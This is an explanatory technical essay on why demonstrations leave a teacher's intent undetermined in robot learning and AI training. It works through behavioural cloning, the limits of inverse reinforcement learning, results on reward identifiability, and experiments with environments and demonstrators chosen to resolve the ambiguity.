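# Why Demonstrations Leave Intent Undetermined in Robot Teaching and AI Training

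## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Learning from demonstration teaches a robot or an AI model by recording someone doing a task and letting the machine generalise from the recording. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, trace it to the factory robots of the early 1980s, where it promised to cut the cost of programming each machine by hand. Developers of language models do something similar when they train one on example responses. In both settings, the recording shows what the demonstrator did but not their intent, meaning what they wanted to bring about and which limits they wanted the learner to keep to. A learner can therefore copy an incidental feature of the example and miss the goal.

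Bensch and Hellström, in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, give a small example. A robot stands in a room with balls and cubes, and its camera can tell red, blue and green apart. The teacher wants it to collect the balls. To show this, the teacher steers the robot by remote control to a green ball and grips it. At least four readings fit what happened:

- grip green balls only;
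- grip a ball of any colour;
- grip any green object, ball or cube;
- grip any object at all.

The teacher meant the second reading, but nothing in the recording favours it. As data, the demonstration is the pair (ball, green), which fits all four readings. Even this tiny world allows 63 readings, including these four.

The robot has correctly seen that the object is a ball and that it is green, but it has no sign of which fact mattered, so a better camera would not help. Bensch and Hellström point out that a human onlooker with superior eyesight could not be certain either. Extra sensing can even make matters worse. A colour-blind robot that copied everything it perceived would collect balls, as the teacher wished. Limiting the sensors suits a machine built for one job, but a robot meant to learn many tasks needs many sensors, most of them irrelevant to any given task. Repetition does not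 help either, because a teacher who grips a green ball ten times in a row has ruled out none of the four readings.

In *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration*, a robot arm moves across a table and stops above a green cube. The path may matter, or only the end point. If only the end point matters, the target could be a fixed spot on the table, a spot at a certain distance from where the arm began, or wherever the cube happens to be. To do more than replay the recording, a learner needs some basis for choosing among these possibilities, and the recording does not contain one. Machine-learning researchers call this basis a bias, a term that doesn't imply unfairness here. Engineers supply it when they decide which sensors the robot may use, build in ready-made skills, or tell it to look out for a red ball. When a robot generalises the way its teacher hoped, it is partly because of those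 decisions.

### The basic methods

A robot receives a demonstration as a log of sensor readings and the actions the teacher issued at each step. Training uses demonstrations as examples to build a policy, which is the rule a learner follows to choose an action based on what it observes.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to build a policy from demonstrations. It treats them as a set of examples, each pairing a situation with the action the demonstrator took. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. Engineers collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (a neural network, say), choose a loss that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjust the policy until the loss is small. A common loss is the average of −log π(a | x) over the recordings, where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy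 assigns to the demonstrator's action a in situation x. Only recorded situations enter that average. If every recording shows a green ball, a policy that would grip any ball and a policy that would grip only green ones can reach the same loss.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the method's assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the right action for any state can be learned from the demonstrations. This may well be true for the states in the log, but the demonstrations don't establish the right action for states outside it, such as the one with the blue ball.

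A reward function represents the goal by giving situations and actions a numerical score. Engineers can write one by hand, but they use demonstrations when the goal is too hard to put into a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers from the demonstrations a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a good choice. The robot can then look for its own way to get a high score.

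The textbook illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behavioural cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might pick up a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, which carries over to new streets. But fast roads often have few stop signs, so the routes may not show which of the two the expert cared about. The textbook calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. According to *Masked IRL* (2025), learned reward models often pick up accidental correlations in the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs further assumptions about which reward functions are plausible before it can capture the expert's intent, as the textbook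 says it does.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of other data. For a language model, the demonstrations are example responses, which the model learns to reproduce. Robot builders also use fine-tuning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 10 to 150 demonstrations were used to adapt OpenVLA, a pretrained robot model, to new tasks on one type of arm. As in behavioural cloning, the model is still trained to match the examples. Its earlier training may lead it to favour one interpretation of them, but not necessarily the one the demonstrator intended.

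### What to imitate and how to imitate

Roboticists split the problem of copying a skill into several questions, and most research has addressed two of them, "what to imitate" and "how to imitate". Billard and colleagues illustrate both with a robot that learns to move a chess queen forward. The teacher guides the robot's arm through the move several times, starting the hand from a different place each time. The robot must first work out what to imitate, which is the part of the motion that matters. Here that part is a short stretch in the plane defined by three chess pieces, while the hand's approach can vary. The robot must then work out how to imitate the move when the pieces are somewhere else, by finding joint movements that respect both the task and the limits of its body.

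Undetermined intent belongs to the first question. A robot with a perfect answer to the second could still carry out the wrong task flawlessly.

Billard and colleagues describe a common way to answer "what to imitate". The robot learns a metric, a set of weights for how much each component of the skill matters, which they regard as a quantitative expression of the user's intentions. The robot finds these weights by looking for what stays the same across demonstrations given under slightly different conditions. This works for the queen because the teacher varied what did not matter. If the teacher in the green-ball room had gripped only green balls, the robot would have weighted colour as essential.

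A robot can also miss a feature that matters to the demonstrator. People do not attend to every important feature while they demonstrate, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out, and current methods treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature carries little weight. Suppose someone carrying cups across a kitchen wants to keep them away from a laptop, but is not thinking about the laptop during the recording. The distance to the laptop will vary between demonstrations, and the robot will infer that it is unimportant.

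### Failures with other causes

A robot may do the wrong thing after a demonstration because the teacher was clumsy, not because the robot misread the teacher. *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* notes that recorded sequences can contain mistakes that the robot should not repeat. An onlooker may still see clearly what the teacher was trying to do. Better demonstrations fix this problem, as does discarding the bad ones if someone can score them.

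The robot's body may also differ from the teacher's. A human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper cannot, so the robot has to work out which of its own movements corresponds to the one it saw. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Teachers can avoid most of it by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand, because the recording then contains the robot's own actions.

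The learner may also fail because it lacks the skill, as when it heads for the right object but drops it. Policies trained by behavioural cloning are prone to this because a small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The usual remedy is to add demonstrations from the positions the robot actually gets into.

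The green-ball scene is useful because it has none of these problems. The teacher makes no mistake, the robot's own motors carry out the demonstration, and Bensch and Hellström assume that the robot already has a gripping skill and only has to fill in which object to grip. The robot could grip a blue ball just as easily, and the demonstration leaves open only whether it should.

### Changing the situation

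To find out which reading a learner has adopted, an experimenter has to test it in a situation where the readings lead to different actions. Two new rooms are enough to test the green-ball robot.

| Reading | Green ball alone | Blue ball and green cube | Red cube alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green balls only | grips it | grips nothing | grips nothing |
| Any ball | grips it | grips the ball | grips nothing |
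| Any green object | grips it | grips the cube | grips nothing |
| Any object | grips it | grips either | grips it |

The demonstration covers only the first room, where all four readings lead to the same behavior. The test shows what the learner has picked up, but only the teacher can say whether that is what they wanted. It also helps to watch how the learner fails. A robot that drives straight to the green cube and lifts it has followed one of the readings, while a robot that fumbles at the blue ball may only lack skill.

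In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on policies that take a camera image and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Such policies succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks, but its test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes. In one task, the instruction is to put the salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the policy grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper on the empty spot. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

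Moving the bottle is a slightly fairer test than removing it, since no action could satisfy the instruction once the bottle was gone. Zhou and colleagues found that even small shifts sent the arm towards the object's old position. For two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero soon after the displacement passed 0.2 on their scale. The third, π0.5, continued to have some success up to about 0.4. A policy with poor aim would also miss the bottle, but it would not keep heading for the bottle's old position. Throughout training, the same actions had satisfied both "put the dressing in the basket" and "repeat this movement in this scene", and the policies' behaviour in these tests matched the second.

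Developers often judge a policy by how well it predicts held-out demonstrations, which they set aside before training. This check catches a policy that has merely memorised its training examples. It cannot distinguish between two interpretations that agree on every held-out example, and they usually will agree, because the held-out examples come from the same teacher, room and habits as the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar cases outside robotics, in areas including medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where models with equally strong held-out scores behaved very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) gives the formal reason, which is that minimising error on data from one domain does not determine how a model performs outside it.

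In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether policies with low error on held-out demonstrations also succeed on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on up to 200 demonstrations, measured their error on 25 others, and compared those errors with the results of 930 runs on the robot. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position.

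No held-out demonstration could have exposed that failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The recordings also began with a short, incidental pause before the first movement, during which the correct prediction was to stay still. Cowling compares the result to driving policies that learn from stationary cars to remain stationary. This is related to causal confusion, where a policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions without causing them. After Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success for matched policies rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, although their held-out scores looked slightly worse.

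The size of the gap is uncertain. The study covers one task on one arm, the room was dimmer during the runs than during the recordings, and the winning policy's error was measured over fewer future steps than most of the other policies' errors, which makes it look lower. Two of the policies can be compared directly. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, but one succeeded in 38% of runs and the other in 73%, and nearly all of the difference came from how often the arm started. Among runs in which the arm did start, versions of one of these policies with lower held-out error succeeded clearly more often.

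The score on held-out demonstrations measures competence only in scenes like the recorded ones. Cowling's task always had one green ball and two red ones, so a policy that had learned to take the green ball would do as well on all 25 held-out demonstrations as one that had learned to take whichever ball differs from the other two. In a scene with one red ball between two green ones, the first policy would take a green ball and the second would take the red one.

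## Theoretical results on how many goals fit the same behaviour

The green-ball room has so few kinds of object that every task the teacher might have had in mind can be counted. Two shapes and three colours make six kinds. Bensch and Hellström represent an intention as the set of kinds the robot may grip, so "green balls only" is a set with one member and "any ball" is a set with three. Six kinds form 2⁶ = 64 sets, and leaving out the empty set gives the 63 readings mentioned earlier, which they call hypotheses.

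Each demonstration rules out the hypotheses that do not contain the object the teacher gripped. After a green ball, 32 remain, because the green ball must be in the set while each of the other five objects may be in or out. A red ball then leaves 16, and a blue ball leaves 8. The teacher has now gripped every kind of ball in the room, and the remaining hypotheses all contain the three balls but differ in which cubes they include, from none to all three.

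More demonstrations of gripping balls rule out nothing, because all 8 hypotheses allow it. Demonstrating a grip on a cube would shorten the list, but it would also rule out "balls only", the hypothesis the teacher intends. A demonstration of wanted behaviour can only rule out hypotheses too narrow to include that behaviour. "Grip anything" includes every grip, so no such demonstration can rule it out. The teacher has to add another kind of evidence, for instance by refusing a cube.

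The number of hypotheses grows quickly as the robot distinguishes more properties. If it could also tell four sizes apart, there would be 24 kinds of object and 16,777,215 hypotheses. Bensch and Hellström's larger example adds a fourth property with six values, which makes 144 kinds of object and about 10⁴³ hypotheses. Each new kind of object that the teacher grips halves the number of hypotheses, so gripping a dozen kinds would still leave more than 10³⁹.

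### Restricting the list

Engineers avoid these numbers by building a robot that cannot represent most of the hypotheses. Bensch and Hellström compare three such restrictions using the larger example.

| What the robot can consider | Hypotheses | An intention it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of objects | about 10⁴³ | none |
| Any choice of values for each property, made separately | 19,845 | "a blue cube or a red ball" |
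| One value, or "does not matter", for each property | 420 | "a blue or green ball" |
| Exactly one value for each property | 144 | "any ball" |

Under the tightest restriction, only one hypothesis fits a single demonstration. No alternatives remain, so the robot infers the wrong goal with certainty if the teacher wanted balls of any colour.

The restriction with 420 hypotheses is more useful. In the small room it allows 12, and only the four from the opening example remain after the teacher grips a green ball. Gripping a red ball then rules out the two that require green. The robot will now grip a blue ball without having seen anyone do so, because the restriction excludes "red or green but not blue". It still cannot choose between "any ball" and "any object", however many balls the teacher grips.

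A teacher who wants only green balls has the opposite difficulty. If the robot can distinguish 100 colours, no demonstration of wanted behaviour will exclude the other 99. Bensch and Hellström suggest giving the robot a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits, or a learning method that treats an unbroken run of green as a sign that green matters. Both would exclude the other 99 colours, but they would also do so if the teacher wanted any ball and had only green ones available.

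### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function instead of a set of objects, and there are infinitely many candidates. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the demonstrator takes an action in some state and moves to a next state with a known probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward.

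Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a condition for every alternative action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving to each state after the demonstrated action and after the alternative. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected discounted total reward from each state under the demonstrated policy. The condition therefore requires that taking the alternative once and then returning to the demonstrated policy never gives a higher expected total.

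A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, and so does any other constant reward. If nothing a person does changes their reward, the demonstrated behaviour is as good as any other. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further experiments can rule out a constant reward. No algorithm could reliably recognise indifference either, because an indifferent person may act exactly like someone with a goal. An algorithm that always identified the indifferent person would also label the person with a goal as indifferent.

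Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. This excludes a constant reward, which is useless as an answer because it makes every policy equally good. But the rule still chooses among reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well, and the demonstrator may not have been pursuing the one it selects.

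### Different rewards, same choices

Many of the competing reward functions differ only in scale or by an added constant. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and both lists lead to the same choices everywhere. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes these choices. Adding a constant is harmless only if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door, where the task ends, should hurry. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and should put off reaching the door.

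Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the best choices. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for a step from s to s' with

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

A robot at A can go straight to the goal G for a reward of 4, or go to B for no reward and from there to G for 10. With γ = 0.5, the direct route is worth 4 and the detour is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is 1 more than the direct route. Now let Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 6 and Φ(G) = 0.

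| Step | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| A to G | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 |
| B to G | 10 | 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 |

The direct route is now worth 2 and the detour 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the detour is still worth 1 more. Both totals have fallen by 2, the potential of the starting state, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Yet the two reward functions would suggest different things about the demonstrator, since getting to B earns a point under R' but is worth nothing in itself under R.

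Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive rescaling and potential shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward may not, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

Demonstrators do not always take the best action, and their mistakes can show how much better one action is than another. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × A), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. With β = 1 and two actions, the person takes the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. Someone who never made a mistake would take it every time in both cases, so an observer could not tell the cases apart.

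Even so, this extra information does not settle the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same policy, they generate the same data, so no estimation method can tell them apart. For a closely related model of noisy choice, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy. Any choice of one number for each state at each time step produces a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, so a task with 100 states and ten time steps leaves 1,000 numbers free to choose. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to environments with continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour places no constraint on rewards in situations the demonstrator never reaches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability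 in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, can reduce the ambiguity.

### When the ambiguity matters

In a simple example, a demonstrator starts in the middle of a corridor with a lamp at its right end and always walks right. The learner knows whether each position is lit and whether it is the right end, and assumes that the reward is w1 for "lit" plus w2 for "right end". Every other position has zero reward. Walking right is optimal whenever w1 + w2 is positive, so the learner can infer only that this sum is positive, not the value of either weight.

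Someone then moves the lamp to the left end. The left end is now worth w1 and the right end w2, so the better direction depends on which weight is larger.

| w1 (lit) | w2 (right end) | Lamp on the right | Lamp on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | goes right | goes left |
| 0 | 1 | goes right | goes right |
| 3 | −2 | goes right | goes left |
| −2 | 3 | goes right | goes right |

All four pairs of weights add up to 1, so a noisily rational demonstrator would not help either. The frequency of wrong turns could reveal the size of w1 + w2, but the robot needs the sign of w1 − w2.

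Common algorithms do not solve this problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can imitate an expert by matching how much of each feature the expert accumulates, and that this does not identify the weights. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also works by matching, raising a weight when the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the learner's own policy produces and lowering it when they contain less. In the original corridor, "lit" and "right end" always occur together, so every update changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its initial value. Once the lamp has moved, a robot whose weights both started at zero has no preference, while one whose weights started at small random values has a preference determined by those values.

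If the lamp is fixed to the wall, any pair of weights with a positive sum will take the robot to the right place from any starting position, even in a longer corridor.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this contrast into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever the engineer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. A reward function is partially identifiable when several of them produce the same data. This is harmless for the task at hand exactly when, for every two reward functions,

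f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

In the corridor, f gives the walks with the lamp on the right. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on f. They also agree on g if g is the best direction while the lamp is still on the right, but they disagree if g is the best direction after the lamp moves. The same data can be sufficient for one job but not another, so an engineer has to specify the job before asking whether the demonstrations are good enough.

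Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the data are unlimited, every reward function that fits the data correctly ranks all possible policies for the environment where the robot learned. If the demonstrator is instead perfectly optimal, the data determine which policies are best but, outside trivial cases, not how the others rank. For example, a demonstrator who always puts a box on the top shelf of three may value the shelves at 10, 9 and 0, or at 10, 0 and 9, and the robot needs to know which when the top shelf is full. The ranking matters more routinely because, as Skalse and colleagues note, training often fails to find the best policy, so what the robot does depends on how the inferior ones rank.

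The guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the outcomes of actions change in even one state, two reward functions can fit the original demonstrations equally well yet have different optimal policies. The distance between the two reward functions can be 1, the maximum on the paper's scale of 0 to 1.

Two reward functions that recommend the same behaviour can disagree after a small change to the robot. Suppose that when a robot pushes a cup, the cup lands on a tray half the time and on the floor half the time. One reward function gives 1,000 points for the tray and −996 for the floor, and another swaps these values. Pushing the cup is worth 2 points on average under both, so they recommend the same behaviour. If a slight adjustment to the gripper makes the cup reach the tray 51% of the time, pushing is worth about 22 points under the first function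 and about −18 under the second.

Few people would believe that either function describes what someone wanted. The theorem covers the worst case over all mathematically possible rewards, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strong version depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads to. The corridor example is more worrying in practice because both of its explanations are reasonable.

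A change in patience can have a similar effect. In the example of A, B and G, the same route is best under the original and shaped rewards at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3, the direct route is better under the original rewards (4 against 3), but the detour is better under the shaped ones (2.2 against 2). Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any change of discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

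Researchers have responded by trying to recover less than the true reward or by adding a rule for choosing among candidates. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes the first approach for games in which one player responds to another. It looks for a reward function that approximately preserves the responding player's best responses, and finds that even this can be impossible when all the data come from one fixed pair of policies. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a criterion based on a kind of average, because the rewards that fit may lead to different policies in a new setting. In the corridor, an average that treats the two features alike would favour neither end. A preference for sparse rewards, which put weight on as few features as possible, would select (1, 0) or (0, 1) over an even split but could not choose between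 them.

### Goals and unknown irrationality

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that the learned reward can absorb whatever a model leaves out. A commuter who avoids a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed would then seem to dislike bridges. To correct for this, the learner has to work out the commuter's beliefs and reasoning as well as their goal from the same behaviour.

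Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their skill, habits and biases. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's skill, habits and biases are all part of the planner. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

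Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. They assume the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which it suffers at least half the maximum possible loss.

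Suppose a woman in a corridor always walks to the lamp, wherever it is placed. She may love light and plan well, or she may hate light and always choose the action that is worst by her own standards. Both explanations predict the same steps in every corridor, so moving the lamp cannot show which is true. A robot built to help her needs to know, because it should bring a second lamp if she loves light and take the first away if she hates it.

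The natural response is that the second explanation is absurd and that a sensible learner would prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three explanations that fit any policy:

- The person has no preferences at all, and the planner simply outputs the policy.
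- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and the planner takes the most rewarding action at each step.
- The person gets a penalty for doing what the policy prescribes, and the planner takes the least rewarding action at each step.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a program that generates the policy needs only a few more lines to become one of these three. These three are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation available, at least in a programming language where operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the light-hater who always chooses badly is about as simple as the light-lover who chooses well.

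Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the true explanation to be clearly more complex than the three artificial ones, which they only conjecture. A true account of a person would have to include the size of each of that person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. They also observe that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

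These considerations show that the true explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The conjecture could fail if a person's actions really do come from a planner working on a reward, because that pair might then be the shortest program for the behaviour, and the artificial explanations would be slightly longer. The argument about reversed signs would be almost unaffected, because the choice of programming language can reverse a difference of a few lines of code.

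Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They hope that a machine given a minimal set of such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data. Armstrong develops this idea in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Armstrong's "preference stance" is instead meant to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that a machine has got the preferences right.

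Some assumptions that help a learner infer the goal are quite weak. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that wrongly assumes its demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. They prove that it will still find a reward function with the correct optimal policies in the same environment, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. This condition excludes a demonstrator who always chooses badly, but it fits many robot lessons reasonably well, since the teacher is trying to show the task and usually succeeds.

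The standard models of demonstrators poorly describe someone with a consistent weakness, such as a dieter who eats cake most evenings. They also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor can lead the learner to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. They also cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues (2021) built several known biases into simulated demonstrators. A wrong model of the demonstrator could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

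## Theoretical results on what would identify the goal

A demonstrator who always walks to the right end of a corridor, where there is a lamp, may want to reach the lamp or the right end itself. Observing the demonstrator again after moving the lamp would show which. Several theorems give conditions under which further observations of this kind are enough to single out a reward function.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

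Amin and Singh separate three sources of ambiguity: constant rewards, rescaling, and environments that lack the choice that would distinguish two goals. They call the first two representational ambiguity, which remains however many environments the learner tries. They call the third experimental ambiguity, which a learner can remove if allowed to choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts.

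In one example, a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y might also be worth something to them, but less than x, and the experimenter could not tell from this maze. The experimenter rebuilds the walls and watches again. If the person now goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y has some value, and the experimenter can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

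Amin and Singh first suppose that the learner can make any action lead to any state. The learner finds the person's favourite state by pairing up the states and letting the person stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates in each experiment. It finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, it then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose the best state is worth 10 and the worst 0. If the person would rather stay than take a 50% chance of the best state, they value the current state at 5 or more. If they accept the gamble at 75%, they value it at 7.5 or less. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner will tolerate.

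An experimenter can move walls but cannot make a step to the left end in the opposite corner. For a fixed list of possible environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy procedure:

1. Keep the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far.
2. For each environment on the list, work out how much of this set each possible response would rule out, and note the smallest amount.
3. Choose the environment where that smallest amount is largest, watch the person there, and discard the rewards that no longer fit.

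If the best possible strategy needs n experiments to rule out a given volume of rewards, the greedy procedure comes within ε of ruling out that volume after about n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a 10×10 grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they found left an average error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated square. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that also picks mazes adaptively, for an expert who walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. The learner recovered the positions of all three goals and most of the lava.

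### Two environments or two discount factors

Amin and Singh's demonstrator never makes a mistake. Cao and colleagues assume a noisier person, who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their own choices, a measure of how evenly they spread them over the available actions. As with Boltzmann rationality, the frequencies of this person's actions show how much better one is than another. Even so, every reward function of the following form fits a given policy π:

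f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

Here T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s', the sum runs over all next states s', and v(s) is the value of being in state s. Any choice of v will do. The person may take an action because they like it or because of where it leads, and the policy reflects only the two reasons combined. If the person becomes less patient, or the action starts to lead somewhere else, the value of where it leads changes, but how much they like the action itself does not.

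The theorem makes this precise. Take two environments with discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities T and T̃. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s')

can hold for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. Suppose the same reward function governs behaviour in both environments. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies determine that function up to an added constant. In words, no adjustment to the values of the states can alter the inferred rewards identically in both places, except one that shifts every reward by the same amount.

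The earlier example of A, B and G shows how a second discount factor can help identify the reward. The direct route from A to G gave a reward of 4, and the detour gave nothing on the way to B and then 10. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a person takes the detour 73% of the time under both the original reward and its shaped version. With γ = 0.3, they take it 27% of the time under the original and 55% under the shaped version, so observing them at both discount factors rules out one of the two rewards.

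The two observations show that the step from B to G is worth 10 and that the direct step from A is worth 4 more than the step from A to B. They don't show whether the person also gets a point for any move out of A. The person always leaves A and never comes back, so this point would not affect their choices at either level of patience. To find out, the learner would need an environment with a way back to A.

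Demonstrations in two environments that look very different can also provide no information about the person's goal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a world with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Whatever the person does, the next state is 0 with probability 75% in one version of this world and 25% in another. Someone who loves state 1 and someone who hates it will both choose at random in both versions, because their actions have no effect. Environments are therefore "sufficiently different" only if they differ in the effects of the person's actions, not just in their surroundings.

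Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment can be enough, because a known deadline can replace a second discount factor if the reward does not change over time, the learner knows the value of the final state, and the actions give enough access to the different states. With one step left, the person's choices depend only on immediate rewards and that final value, but choices made with more time left also depend on what comes later, so the learner can separate immediate rewards from later ones.

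### Several demonstrators

A learner can also watch different people, as long as they want the same thing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check. The demonstrators must share the states, the actions and the reward function, but differ in patience or in where their actions lead. Each policy contributes equations for the unknown values v. With two demonstrators and |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the matrix of equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, which fixes everything except the added constant.

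This explains why ten experts may be no better than one. In a world with 100 states, two demonstrators need a rank of 199, which they reach if their environments are suitably different. If they are equally patient and work in identical environments, the rank is 100, which is 99 short. Ten such demonstrators would need a rank of 999 and give 900, which is also 99 short. The extra people help the learner estimate their common policy more accurately, but even perfect knowledge of that policy would not supply the 99 missing numbers.

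The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them met it. So did a 100-square grid in which one demonstrator's moves went wrong with probability 0.2 and the other's with probability 0.4. The same grid with two discount factors also met the condition.

But they also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough when part of the world changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a person who enjoys windy days gets that enjoyment whatever they do, so it never affects their choices, and varying the wind between demonstrators doesn't help. In a simulated grid with wind, adding demonstrators narrowed the set of possible rewards only up to the fourth.

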